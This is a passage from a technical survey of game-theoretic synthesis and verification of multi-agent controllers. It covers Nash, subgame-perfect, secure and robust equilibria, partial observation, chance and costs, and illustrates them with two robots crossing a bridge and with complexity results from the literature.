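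The second is that Eve has to choose actions for the agents in W too early. Suppose agent 1 can stay in a state where everyone except agent 2 loses, or leave for a round of matching pennies with agent 2. Agent 1 wins if the coins match, agent 2 wins whatever happens, and agent 0 wins as soon as agent 1 leaves. In an equilibrium, agent 2's strategy is fixed, so agent 1 could always leave and match agent 2's coin. Staying is therefore never an equilibrium outcome, and agent 0 wins in every equilibrium. But in Eve's game, she has to choose agent 1's coin before Adam chooses agent 2's, so she cannot keep her promise to agent 1. The proof treats "for all strategies of the others, agent 1 has a winning answer" as if it meant "agent 1 has one strategy that wins against all of them".

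Changing the rules removes both problems. In each round, Eve chooses agent 0's action and a table, and then Adam chooses the joint move. For each other agent and each combination of the remaining agents' actions, the table lists a recommended action, or possibly none if the agent is outside W. An agent that plays its recommended action joins or stays in W, and one that plays something else moves to D. This matches an equilibrium, where the others' strategies are fixed and an agent considering a deviation can work out their next actions. With these rules, Eve wins if and only if a solution exists.

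The table has at most one entry for each agent and joint move, so the PSPACE and EXPTIME bounds still hold. The polynomial bound for a fixed number of agents may not hold, because the number of possible tables grows exponentially with the number of actions. It holds if the number of actions is also bounded, as with robots that can only go or wait. The original game needs no changes if at most one agent besides agent 0 has a choice in each state.

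### Controllers that leave no rational reply

A controller can also pass the non-cooperative test because no rational reply to it exists. Suppose agent 0 can go left or right and loses either way. If it goes left, all the other agents win. If it goes right, two of them play matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. Going right then counts as a solution, because the requirement that agent 0 win in every equilibrium holds vacuously. Condurache and colleagues describe such strategies as forcing anarchy, and Brice calls this the temptation of chaos.

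A strategy can pass verification only because the game has no equilibrium to check. This cannot happen in turn-based games with yes-or-no goals, because these always have an equilibrium. Brice finds it in turn-based games where agents want a high average reward and an equilibrium must meet a stricter condition. In one of these games, the controlled agent has no choices and always receives 0, yet its only strategy is verified as guaranteeing more than 1.

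The simplest remedy is to require that at least one rational reply exists. Condurache and colleagues suggest this, and Kupferman and Shenwald make it part of their definition. They add that agents may still fail to find the equilibrium. Suppose two agents play matching pennies with a third option, to decline. Both win if both decline, and both lose if only one does. Declining together is an equilibrium, but agents that start with heads or tails and take turns switching to their best response will alternate between heads and tails forever.

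Another remedy from Condurache and colleagues is to consider only games where at most one agent besides agent 0 has a choice in each state. Once agent 0's strategy is fixed, such a game behaves like a turn-based one, so a rational reply always exists.

Brice proposes to judge a controller by the most rational replies that exist. For a given controller, let ε be the smallest number such that some reply leaves no agent able to gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. The controller must then reach its target against all such replies. In the average-reward games, this raises the complexity of checking a controller from coNP-complete to P^NP-complete, because the algorithm first has to find ε with a series of NP queries. With yes-or-no goals and pure strategies, an agent can gain only 0 or 1, so ε is 1 if no rational reply exists. Every behaviour is then allowed and the controller has to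 win in the worst case, so going right in the example correctly fails the check.

### Rational agents or the worst case

Brice illustrates the choice between the two kinds of guarantee with an elevator and a self-driving car. A hospital elevator should reach the floors that people request even if a child keeps pressing the same button, so its designer has good reason to prepare for every behaviour. A self-driving car must not kill anyone, but if its designer assumed that all other drivers might conspire against the passenger, the best strategy would be to leave the car in the garage.

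A worst-case guarantee requires no knowledge of what the other agents want, whereas a rational guarantee depends on a correct list of their goals, and even a small error in that list can invalidate it. The controller that always goes is safe against every rational B that wants to get across. But if B wants to cross before A, it loses whatever it does against this controller, so crashing is as rational as any other reply. Kupferman and colleagues point out that this is a general weakness of yes-or-no goals, which give an agent that cannot win no reason to follow any particular strategy. The rational guarantee also does not apply if B's software is faulty.

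An older way to relax the worst case is to write assumptions about the environment into the specification, so that the controller has to meet its goal only if the assumptions hold. The controller can then satisfy the specification by making the assumptions false, a weakness much like the temptation of chaos. Suppose A's specification is "if B crosses first, then A follows". A controller that goes at once always satisfies it, because either A crosses first or the robots crash, so B never crosses first. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) reports that conventional algorithms often produce systems that work against their assumptions in this way. It offers a procedure that looks for the highest possible level of cooperation between system and environment, with the same worst-case complexity as ordinary LTL synthesis. According to *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018), the problem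 also disappears if the environment can make the assumption true whatever the controller does. The assumption in the example fails this condition, since B cannot ensure that it crosses first.

*Rational Capability in Concurrent Games* (Li, Lorini and Mittelmann, 2025) uses a weaker notion of rationality, under which an agent avoids a strategy only if another of its strategies does better whatever the other agents do. The agent does not have to guess how they will act. The paper's example of two vehicles at a crossing is almost the same as the bridge. For robot B, this notion rules out waiting forever once A is across, because following is certain to be better. But while both robots are waiting it rules out nothing, since A might copy any alternative that B considers, so A still has no guarantee of getting across.

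The two kinds of guarantee can be combined, and for robots and vehicles this is often the better choice. If A waits until B is across and then goes, no behaviour of B can cause a crash, so safety holds in the worst case. If B wants to get across, it will go at some point in every rational reply, and then A crosses too. Only A's progress depends on B's goal, so a mistake about that goal can delay A but cannot cause a collision. However, A always goes second, and if B runs the same controller, both wait forever. Safety and progress are seldom this easy to separate in real traffic, because a moving car cannot rule out every collision. Human drivers also make mistakes that cannot be predicted from their goals.

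The rational assumption suits software agents better, since their owners can state their goals as formulas and publish the protocols they follow. Some participants may still be attackers. Kupferman and Shenwald let the designer treat each agent as controlled, as willing to follow a suggested strategy unless it can gain by deviating, or as rational but unable to receive suggestions. A hostile agent can be modelled as one whose goal is that the system fails. In the file-sharing network, agent 0 can then rely on tit for tat with ordinary users, but no strategy guarantees it downloads if its only partner is hostile.

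## What a Nash equilibrium does not protect against

A Nash equilibrium leaves other dangers open besides a hostile user. The definition covers only a single agent that changes its strategy in order to win while all the others carry out the plan exactly, including its threats. Real agents may follow different plans, decline to carry out a threat, join forces, or do damage without gaining anything. Researchers have proposed stronger equilibria for most of these cases, but these often need more computation and are mostly for turn-based games.

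### Equilibria that do not fit together

Suppose each robot's goal is to get across the bridge, and each owner would also rather not wait. Two equilibria stand out, "A first" and "B first", in which the named robot goes at once and the other follows. The result depends on which equilibrium each owner has in mind:

| | B's controller comes from "A first" | B's controller comes from "B first" |
|---|---|---|
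| A's controller comes from "A first" | A crosses, then B | crash |
| A's controller comes from "B first" | both wait forever | B crosses, then A |

Both robots get across in every pure equilibrium, so rational verification confirms that they never crash in one. The crash in the table happens when each robot follows its strategy from a different equilibrium, and two such strategies need not form an equilibrium together.

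Zero-sum games do not have this problem. If one side wins in a pure equilibrium, its strategy must win against every strategy of the opponent, since otherwise the opponent could switch to a strategy that wins.

When agents have separate goals, the guarantee depends on all of them following the same equilibrium. A single run of the synthesis software ensures this by giving each robot its half of one solution. Two separate runs may produce different equilibria, even with the same software. For example, if the software favours whichever agent comes first in the input, and each owner lists their own robot first, both robots receive the instruction to go.

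The robots can also agree by sending messages. Once both know that the plan is "A first", neither gains by departing from it, so the agreement needs no enforcement. But if each announces its own preferred plan at the same time, they still have no agreement and need a rule such as "the lower serial number goes first".

Two indistinguishable robots cannot follow such a rule. If they run identical pure controllers, they always do the same thing in *both waiting*, so they crash or wait forever. They can break the tie by randomising. If each robot goes with probability p at every step, they crash with probability p/(2 − p). For p = 1/100 this is about half a percent, but it takes about 50 steps on average before either robot moves.

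### Empty threats

Now suppose the game is turn-based, so that within each step B sees whether A has entered the bridge before deciding. A wants to cross first, and B only wants to get across. Consider a plan in which B goes first and A follows, but if A enters first, B enters too and they crash. A loses under this plan, but entering first would not help it, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium.

B would have no reason to carry out this threat, because once A has entered, B gets across by waiting and loses by crashing. Brice gives an example in which everyone loses out. Two people decide in turn whether to sign a document, and they earn money only if both sign. If each plans never to sign, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, even though the second would gain by signing once the first had signed.

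A strategy profile is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the strategies for the rest of the game form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that arise only when someone departs from the plan. In the turn-based bridge game, B must therefore get across after A has entered, so A can win by entering and crosses first in every subgame-perfect equilibrium.

In the concurrent bridge game, by contrast, "B first" is subgame-perfect because it does not rely on a threat. If A goes at the first step, the robots crash because B is going at the same moment.

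### Computing subgame-perfect equilibria

Brice and Raskin (2021), in *On the Complexity of SPEs in Parity Games*, describe subgame-perfect equilibria of turn-based games through what each agent can insist on. For yes-or-no goals, the idea amounts to marking states:

1. Start without any marks.
2. Mark every state where the agent to move can make sure that it wins, provided that no other agent accepts a loss after passing through a marked state of its own.
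3. Repeat step 2 until no new marks appear.

A play respects the marks if, for every marked state it visits, the agent that moves there wins. The plays that respect the marks made in the first round are the outcomes of Nash equilibria, and those that respect the final marks are the outcomes of subgame-perfect equilibria. The method requires goals that depend only on the long run, so the bridge example again needs two copies of the state *both across* to record who crossed first.

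| State | Who moves | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| both waiting | A | no mark | mark |
| A has entered | B | mark | mark |
| A has waited | B | mark | mark |
| A across | B | mark | mark |
| B across | A | no mark | no mark |

In the first round, B can still answer A's entry with a crash, so *both waiting* has no mark. In the second round, B has a mark at *A has entered*, so B may not accept a loss there. A can then enter safely, and *both waiting* gets a mark.

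An algorithm can guess a set of marks that step 2 leaves unchanged instead of computing the marks round by round. Such a set contains all the marks from the procedure above and perhaps more, so any play that respects it is the outcome of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Brice and Raskin use the underlying theory to show that the constrained problem for parity goals is NP-complete, where earlier work had left a gap between NP and EXPTIME.

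The next table compares the constrained problem for the two kinds of equilibrium. All entries are for turn-based games and pure strategies.

| Goal | Nash | Subgame-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability, safety | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Büchi | in P | in NP |
| Co-Büchi, parity | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rankings of finitely many outcomes, given by automata | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
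| The same, with a fixed number of outcomes per agent | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Reachability goals are harder here than parity goals because the plan must cover many histories. After several departures, any subset of the k agents may already have reached their targets, which gives 2ᵏ possible sets. A Nash equilibrium only has to account for departures by one agent.

The PSPACE result for reachability comes from *Constrained Existence Problem for Weak Subgame Perfect Equilibria with ω-Regular Boolean Objectives* (Brihaye, Goeminne and Bruyère, 2018). A weak subgame-perfect equilibrium only has to withstand agents that depart from their strategies finitely many times. This makes no difference for reachability goals, because an agent that reaches its target does so after finitely many steps and can then return to the plan, but it matters for safety goals. If a robot plans to drive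 off a ledge at the next step, whatever has happened so far, it can survive only by departing from this plan at every step, so the plan is a weak subgame-perfect equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one. Alluwaym and colleagues report that the problem is also PSPACE-complete for ordinary subgame-perfect equilibria with safety goals.

The last two rows are from Bruyère, Grandmont and colleagues (2026), in *Subgame Perfection in Graph Games with ω-Recognizable Preference Relations*. Their agents may distinguish more than two outcomes, and the hardness result for subgame-perfect equilibria needs only three outcomes per agent. With three outcomes, a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not even exist, whereas turn-based games with yes-or-no goals always have one. In an example due to Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille, two agents take turns, and each may stop the game or pass:

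| Result | Agent 1's ranking | Agent 2's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| agent 1 stops | second | worst |
| agent 2 stops | best | second |
| nobody ever stops | worst | best |

If agent 1 planned never to stop from some point on, agent 2 would not stop either, and agent 1 would do better by stopping. Agent 1 must therefore plan to stop at infinitely many of its turns. If it passed at the earlier of two consecutive such turns, agent 2 would stop before the later one to avoid its worst result. Agent 1 would then do better by passing at the earlier turn, which contradicts its plan to stop there.

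Much less is known about concurrent games. Some have no pure Nash equilibrium, and therefore no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium. Brice notes that strategy logic, a language that can refer to strategies directly, can express subgame-perfect equilibria for LTL goals. This gives a general method, but Li and colleagues point out that checking strategy logic formulas is non-elementary, so no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time.

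### Equilibria without memory

A subgame-perfect equilibrium has to prescribe a reaction to every history, but this does not always take memory. The memoryless randomised equilibria that Alluwaym and colleagues construct for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi goals are subgame-perfect, and they are equilibria from every state. The result holds for turn-based games without chance. The construction works backwards from the regions where plays end up:

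1. Find a strongly connected component that no transition leaves. Let every agent choose its next state there at random, with equal probabilities.
2. If a safety or co-Büchi agent would lose there but could win by confining the game to part of the component, fix the moves that do this, delete the alternatives and return to step 1.
3. Outside the component, let an agent move to a settled state if it wins from there. If it would lose from there and has another option, delete the transition.
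4. If an agent has only one transition left, and it leads to a settled state, let the agent take it.
5. Repeat until all states are settled.

The circle of six agents shows why randomisation is needed. Suppose the three agents whose goal is for the token to travel all pass it clockwise in every round. The other three, whose goal is to keep it close, then do best by passing it straight back, which traps it between two agents. But a trapped agent could win by passing anticlockwise instead. The other pure memoryless choices fail in similar ways. If everyone passes at random, the token keeps travelling around the whole circle, and no single agent can prevent this.

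For more complex goals, a memoryless equilibrium may not exist even if agents can randomise. Alluwaym and colleagues describe a game in which two agents take turns showing heads or tails forever. If both eventually stop changing sides, the first wins if the coins match and the second wins if they differ. If only one keeps changing, the other wins. If both keep changing, both lose. A memoryless agent either always shows the same side or chooses at random each turn. If each agent sticks to one side, the loser can win by switching to the other side. If one or both randomise, an agent that randomises loses and could win by sticking to a suitable side.

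Pure memoryless strategies suffice for reachability and safety goals if every target and every forbidden state is final, for example when a robot's task ends on arrival. Without this restriction, it is still open whether they suffice when all agents have reachability goals, or when all have safety goals.

### Agents that harm others at no cost

Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria do not account for how a deviation affects the other agents. In a secure equilibrium, an agent that changes only its own strategy can neither improve its own result nor make another agent lose while keeping its own result the same and helping nobody else.

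In the concurrent bridge game where A wants to cross first and B only wants to get across, subgame perfection allows two plans, and this condition rules out one of them. "B first" is not secure, because A loses anyway and can make B lose too by going at the same moment. "A first" is secure, because both robots win and neither can harm the other without also losing.

If each robot's objective is to cross first, however, the loser can always cause a crash without worsening its own result. The only pure secure equilibria are then those in which both robots go at the first step and crash. Neither can improve its result by waiting, since the other would cross first.

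*Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games* (Mizuno, Takata and Seki, 2025) studies turn-based games, which always have a secure equilibrium. Its algorithm decides whether one exists with given winners and losers. For each agent, it first computes the states from which the other agents can prevent that agent from reaching a result it prefers, including one that is the same for itself but worse for others. It then looks for a play that stays within these states and has the required winners.

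Their example has three agents on a triangle, each controlling one corner. An agent can move the game clockwise or anticlockwise, or end it in a state where only the agent before it in clockwise order wins. If the game keeps going round clockwise, everyone wins. If an agent reverses the direction, the next agent to move ends the game and the offender loses. This is a secure equilibrium, but it relies on an empty threat, because the punishing agent also loses when it could have won by resuming the clockwise direction.

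Mizuno and colleagues show that the constrained problem is in coNP for Büchi goals, in NP for co-Büchi goals and in PSPACE for parity goals. They also show that it is P-hard for Büchi and co-Büchi goals, and both NP-hard and coNP-hard for parity goals. These upper and lower bounds don't match, so the exact complexity is open. For Büchi goals, the upper bound is higher than for Nash equilibria, where the problem is in P.

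### Agents that act together

The two robots that never push the heavy crate are in a Nash equilibrium, even though they could win by pushing it together. This cannot happen in a strong equilibrium, where no coalition can profit by changing its members' strategies together. Brice notes that some definitions count a coalition as profiting if just one member gains, while others also require that no member loses.

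Joint deviations are realistic in networks. *Robust Equilibria in Mean-Payoff Games* (Brenguier, 2013) points out that one person may control both a laptop and a phone, which the model treats as separate agents. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007) adds that someone may hijack a group of nodes, or an agent may win others over with threats or side payments.

#### Robust equilibria in concurrent games

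In Brenguier's work, a (k, t)-robust equilibrium is a profile that is both k-resilient and t-immune. A profile is k-resilient if no coalition of k agents can improve the result of any of its members, and t-immune if no t agents can worsen the result of anyone else. Under the 2007 definition, a coalition succeeds only if all its members gain, but the t unpredictable agents may help it.

Brenguier's example is a server with two connection slots that checks the second slot only when the first is empty. A client that reconnects immediately after each download can occupy the first slot every time, so the other client never gets its file. With this design, no behaviour of the clients is 1-resilient or 1-immune.

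Immunity is a strong requirement. On the bridge, no pure profile in which both robots cross is 1-immune, because the second robot can always crash into the first. If t is the number of other agents, an agent that wins in a t-immune profile must have a winning strategy, which is the worst-case guarantee again.

These results apply to concurrent games in which agents see each other's actions and want a high average reward per step. Deciding whether a robust equilibrium exists is PSPACE-complete for pure strategies. It is undecidable for randomised strategies with memory, even for ordinary Nash equilibria among three agents. The reduction to the deviator game does not depend on the kind of goal, so it also works for yes-or-no goals. The deviator game records which agents have deviated, and there may now be several.

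#### Strong secure equilibria

Brice et al. introduced strong secure equilibria in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024), which studies protocols for exchanging items fairly. A profile is a strong secure equilibrium if no coalition can make an outside agent worse off without making one of its own members worse off. The condition concerns only harm, so a coalition may still be able to improve its own results. This doesn't matter for a protocol under which every agent wins, because no agent can do better.

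Suppose three agents exchange items forever, and each pair uses the third agent as an intermediary. The intermediary could help one partner cheat the other, but the victim would then stop dealing with both of them, and the intermediary would lose its own exchanges with the victim. Because cheating would harm a member of the coalition, the protocol is safe without an authority that everyone trusts.

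The same definition covers other assumptions about agents. A fully hostile agent can be modelled as one that always wins, since nothing can harm it and it is free to join any attack. A fully trusted agent can be modelled as one that loses as soon as anyone else does, so it never takes part in an attack. If B is fully hostile, A can win in a strong secure equilibrium on the bridge only if A has a winning strategy, and A has none from *both waiting*.

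Brice proves that, in turn-based games, finding a strong secure equilibrium with given winners and losers is PSPACE-complete for parity goals and EXPTIME-complete if parity automata define the goals. The algorithms use a version of the deviator game in which Prover proposes each move and Challenger either accepts it or makes the agent whose turn it is deviate. After a deviation, Challenger wins if every agent that has deviated does at least as well as planned and some agent does worse than planned.

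For parity goals, polynomial memory is enough because the set of departed agents only grows, so it changes at most once per agent. With automata, the game state must also include the state of every agent's automaton, which can keep changing. If the numbers of agents and priorities are fixed, the problem with automata can be solved in polynomial time.

### Assuming less about rationality

Every equilibrium described so far requires agents to predict each other's strategies. Li and colleagues study concurrent games using a notion of rationality that does not require this, because it excludes only dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another strategy does better whatever the other agents do.

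With yes-or-no goals, this condition rules out very little. One strategy can be strictly better than another against every behaviour only if it always wins and the other always loses, so an agent without a winning strategy has no strictly dominated strategies. Li and colleagues use a finer ranking in their example of two vehicles at a crossing, where getting across is better than not getting across, and a collision is worst.

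Li and colleagues extend ATL with an operator for what a coalition can enforce using only undominated strategies. The operator restricts only the coalition's strategies, so whatever a coalition can enforce in this sense, it can also enforce in the ordinary sense. Each vehicle can avoid a collision by waiting, which is an undominated strategy. But the two vehicles together can also choose undominated strategies that make them collide, because moving immediately is reasonable for each on its own. Li and colleagues attribute this to preferences belonging to individuals and not to groups. They plan to study group preferences and agents that expect others to avoid dominated strategies.

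A stricter test would reject a strategy if another one succeeds against all the same behaviours and at least one more. Strategies that pass are called best-effort strategies. On the bridge, the test rejects a controller that never moves, because following B once it is across succeeds against more behaviours. But it doesn't reject any plan to go at step t, or to follow if the other robot goes earlier, because the plan for each t fails against a different behaviour. Both robots may therefore still choose t = 1 and crash.

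Checking a formula in Li and colleagues' logic takes polynomial time if preferences are short-sighted, meaning that agents compare plays only by the next state. For general preferences, their approach would have to compare whole strategies, which would take exponential time.

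## Partial observation, chance and costs

The equilibrium algorithms in earlier sections assume that every agent knows the current state, that transitions and strategies involve no chance, and that an agent cares only about whether it meets its goal. A real robot sees only what its sensors pick up, its wheels sometimes slip, and its battery runs down. Dropping even one of these assumptions can make a decidable question undecidable, so much of the research is on restrictions that restore decidability.

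### Agents that see different things

Under partial observation, an agent must choose the same action after any two histories that look alike to it. Suppose B must go at the first step if a signal at A's end of the bridge is green, and wait if it is red. If only A can see the signal, B has no strategy that always succeeds, although the two robots together have all the necessary information. An algorithm therefore cannot treat a coalition whose members see different things as a single player.

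Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, posed the problem of finding a finite-state program for each of several processors connected by given links, so that together the programs satisfy a temporal formula whatever inputs the environment supplies. The problem is undecidable even for two processors that each receive a private input and cannot communicate.

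The proof resembles the questioning of two witnesses in separate rooms. Take any Turing machine M, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Its configuration at any moment is a string of symbols. The environment sends each processor "start" signals in private, and the formula makes four demands:

1. After its first signal, a processor prints M's initial configuration, one symbol at a time.
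2. If both processors start printing together after the same number of signals, they print the same configuration.
3. If they start together and one has had one more signal, it prints the configuration that M reaches one step after the other's.
4. If the signals keep coming, each processor eventually prints a configuration in which M has halted.

A temporal formula can express the third demand because one step of M changes the tape only near a single position, so comparing a few neighbouring symbols at a time is enough. The formula imposes no requirement if the signals come too fast or if one processor gets two signals ahead.

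Neither processor knows how many signals the other has received, so each must answer its k-th signal with M's k-th configuration, since any other answer might contradict what the other prints. If M halts, each program can store the finite list of configurations and the formula is satisfiable. If M runs forever, no programs can meet the fourth demand. An algorithm for synthesis would therefore decide whether M halts, which is impossible.

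A designer can still try all programs with one memory state, then all with two, and so on, checking each combination against the formula. This search finds a solution if there is one, but otherwise never stops. With a limit on the size of the programs, it always stops.

### When different information does no harm

The proof needs two processors that each know something the other does not. For processors that run in step, synthesis is decidable exactly when the arrangement of links rules this out. The simplest such arrangement is a one-way chain, in which each processor knows at least as much as the next. The best-informed processor can work out what the others see and therefore what they will do. An algorithm can replace that processor with a condition on the programs of the remaining ones, and repeat this down the chain. Each replacement can make the condition exponentially larger. *Distributed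 Games For Reactive Systems* describes the problem for such chains as decidable but non-elementary, the same kind of complexity as for strategy logic.

Genest, Gimbert and colleagues (2012), in *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures*, consider processes that run at their own speeds and can exchange everything they know about the past whenever they take part in a shared action. Controller synthesis is decidable in this setting if the communication links contain no cycle. The number of nested exponentials in the running time is the height of the tree that the links form, and there is a matching lower bound.

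Public actions also help when the agents know different things about the starting state but then see every joint move, as in a card game with a secret deal and open play. Transitions are deterministic, so the starting state and the moves determine the current state. An algorithm can therefore follow one copy of the game for each possible deal, and the number of copies never grows. Pnueli and Rosner's proof fails here because the environment cannot query either processor in private.

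### Equilibria when chance plays a part

When a game involves chance, an agent's result is its probability of winning, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Ummels and Wojtczak (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, study turn-based games where, at some states, a fixed probability distribution determines the next state. They prove that such a game always has a Nash equilibrium. However, an earlier algorithm for computing one may return an equilibrium in which every agent loses with probability 1, even if there is another in which they all win with probability 1. No algorithm can decide whether there is an equilibrium in which a given agent wins with probability 1, even if strategies must be pure or have finite memory.

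In *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (2011), Ummels and Wojtczak prove a similar result for turn-based games with deterministic transitions, where agents may randomise and collect rewards in final states. The proof relies on equilibria that force an agent to use an exact probability. Suppose agents A and B can each quit the game, which gives the quitter 1 and agent 0 a penalty. If neither quits, agent 0 chooses between two final states, one that gives A a reward of 2 and B nothing, and one that does the reverse. If agent 0 chooses the first state with probability p, then A expects 2p and B expects 2(1 − p). Both are willing to continue only if each expects at least 1, so p must be exactly 1/2.

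More elaborate versions of this device use probabilities as counters, storing the number n as the probability 1/2ⁿ. Adding one to the counter halves the probability, subtracting one doubles it, and the counter is zero when the probability is 1. Pairs of agents like A and B watch each update, and one of them gains by quitting if the new probability is too high or too low. With 14 agents, such a game can simulate any program with two counters. The game has an equilibrium in which agent 0 expects no loss if and only if the program runs forever.

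*Mixed Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Terminal-Reward Games* (Bouyer, Markey and Stan, 2014) shows that when agents move simultaneously, it is undecidable whether there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which a given agent wins with probability 1. This holds even with three agents and yes-or-no goals, where each agent wants to reach certain final states. The table gives the complexity of this problem.

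| Moves | Transitions | Strategies | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn-based | deterministic | randomised | P |
| simultaneous | deterministic | pure | P |
| simultaneous | deterministic | randomised | undecidable |
| turn-based | random | pure or randomised | undecidable |

If final states can also carry negative rewards, it is undecidable whether a concurrent game has any equilibrium in randomised strategies.

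According to *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems*, it was still open in May 2026 whether an equilibrium always exists when every agent has a reachability goal. An earlier paper had claimed a counterexample with two agents, but Bouyer, Markey and Stan found a flaw in the argument. In the bridge example, whether an equilibrium exists depends on B's exact goal. If B's goal is to stop A from crossing, there is none. If B's goal is to reach *crash*, there is one in which B crosses at once and A stays off the bridge until B has crossed. A wins, and B cannot cause a crash by changing its strategy. Under the first goal, B could win by waiting forever instead.

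### Making the questions decidable again

Ummels and Wojtczak show that the problem with random transitions becomes decidable if the designer specifies, for every agent, whether it must win with probability 1 or lose with probability 1. For parity goals with a bounded number of priorities, the problem can then be solved in polynomial time, and pure strategies with finite memory suffice. The problem is also decidable if only memoryless strategies are allowed, because an algorithm can treat the action probabilities as unknowns and write the equilibrium conditions as polynomial equations and inequalities, which it can solve in PSPACE.

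#### Approximate equilibria

On the bridge with a hostile B, suppose A goes with probability 1/100 at each step while B always waits. A crosses with probability 1, and B can raise its own probability of success only from 0 to 1/100 by going. Neither agent can gain more than one percentage point by changing its strategy, so this is an approximate equilibrium. Bouyer, Markey and Stan report that approximate equilibria in memoryless strategies always exist for games with rewards in final states. An approximate equilibrium can still be bad, because every exact equilibrium is also an approximate one, including the one in which two robots never push the heavy crate.

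*Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games* (2016) instead assumes that agents who leave the plan cannot carry out their new strategies exactly. Suppose A stays off the bridge until B has crossed, and B goes at once. B would prefer to wait forever, but if it has even a small chance of going by accident at each step, it will eventually go, and then A follows. The plan is therefore an equilibrium in this weaker sense. Such equilibria always exist, and an algorithm can compute one in PSPACE.

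#### A fixed number of steps

If the game ends after a known number of steps, a subgame-perfect equilibrium always exists, even with simultaneous moves and random transitions. Backward induction finds one by solving the last step, which is an ordinary one-shot game, then the step before it, and so on.

Suppose the hostile B has to keep A from crossing within T steps. With one step left, B succeeds by going. With two steps left, the robots in effect play matching pennies. In general, with t steps left, each robot goes with probability 1/t, and A crosses with probability (t − 1)/t. For T = 100, that probability is 99 percent.

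*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* shows that checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium for reachability goals is EXPTIME-complete. Checking whether they form a subgame-perfect equilibrium is in PSPACE, although subgame perfection is the stronger condition. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, after any history, no agent can gain by changing one action and then returning to its strategy. An algorithm can test all these changes in parallel, because the strategies that determine their results are fixed. For a Nash equilibrium, the algorithm must compute the best possible deviation, working backwards from the last step, because the best choice at each step depends on the choices after it.

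#### Agents with extreme attitudes to risk

Brice replaces expected rewards with measures that reflect an agent's attitude to risk. An extremely cautious agent considers only the worst result that has a positive probability, and an extreme risk-seeker considers only the best. With yes-or-no goals, the cautious agent is satisfied only if it wins with probability 1, and the risk-seeker is satisfied by any chance of winning. For these agents, it matters only whether a probability is 0, 1 or in between, so they cannot use probabilities as counters. In turn-based games with rewards in final states, the constrained equilibrium problem is then NP-complete, and P-complete if all agents are extreme risk-seekers.

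*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) analyses turn-based games between two sides in which one side needs some goals to hold with probability 1 and others with positive probability. Positive-probability goals are easy to combine, because the side can choose at random at the start among strategies that each achieve one of them. For reachability and safety goals, deciding whether the side can meet all its requirements is PSPACE-complete, which also settles the complexity of rational verification for probabilistic systems with these goals. If the requirements mix "and" with "or", some games have no winning strategy for either side, and the decision problem is NEXPTIME-hard and may be undecidable.

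### Agents that count their costs

In the games of Almagor and colleagues, every transition has a cost for each agent. Each agent tries to minimise its total cost until it first reaches its target. An agent that never reaches its target has infinite cost. Strategies are pure.

Adding costs to a game can remove all pure equilibria, even if every agent is sure to reach its target. In a game with two states, s and t, two agents start in s, both want to reach t, and each chooses action a or b. The game moves to t whatever they choose. If they choose the same action, agent 1 incurs a cost of 1 and agent 2 incurs none. If they choose different actions, the costs are swapped. The agent that incurs the cost could have avoided it by choosing its other action, so there is no pure equilibrium. Without the costs, every strategy profile would be an equilibrium.

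Costs can also remove equilibria that a designer does not want. With yes-or-no goals, the two robots at the bridge can wait a million steps before either crosses and still be in equilibrium. If each step costs a robot 1 until it is across, either robot gains by crossing earlier. In every equilibrium, one robot then crosses at the first step and the other at the second, at costs of 1 and 2.

To check a plan, an algorithm uses the highest cost Cᵢ(u) that the other agents can force on agent i from state u. Suppose agent i would pay c in total under the plan, but leaves it after paying p, with a step that costs d and leads to u. The plan is an equilibrium exactly if

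p + d + Cᵢ(u) ≥ c

for every agent, every point of the plan and every alternative action. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium is NP-complete, as an earlier section explained. Almagor and colleagues note that their results overlap with a 2012 paper by Klimos, Larsen and others.

The polynomial-time method described earlier for Pareto optimal equilibria relies on small costs and a fixed number of agents. With k agents, n states and costs of at most M per step, there are at most about (M · k · n)ᵏ combinations of total costs to consider, which is 10,000 for two agents, five states and costs up to 10.

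Large costs make even the two-agent case hard. Suppose two agents divide the numbers 2, 4 and 6 by playing one round of the two-state game for each number, with the loser paying that number. At the end, either agent can impose a fine of 8 on both. At the start, either agent can instead force a shortcut, on which one of them pays 7 and the other 6. An agent that knows the other's strategy can always arrange to be the one that pays 6, so neither pays more than 6 in an equilibrium. The shortcut is not an equilibrium, so in any equilibrium the agents must divide the total of 12 equally. They can, since 2 + 4 = 6, and the threat of the fine deters both from deviating. With 2, 4 and 8, and the fine and shortcut costs adjusted to match, no equal division exists, so there is no equilibrium.

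Even the best equilibrium can cost far more than a central planner's solution. In another example, two agents can play the two-state game for a total cost of 1, but only if both agree to at the start. If either refuses, each pays 1,000, plus another 1,000 for every further round until they agree to finish. Playing the two-state game is never an equilibrium, because the agent that pays would switch, so the cheapest equilibrium costs 2,000 in total. Other equilibria can be arbitrarily expensive, because if both agents plan to refuse for a million rounds, neither can end the game alone.

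### Long-run averages

A total cost makes little sense for a robot that never stops working, so the average cost per step is more useful. Ummels and Wojtczak show that the constrained equilibrium problem for average rewards is NP-complete with pure strategies and undecidable with randomised ones.

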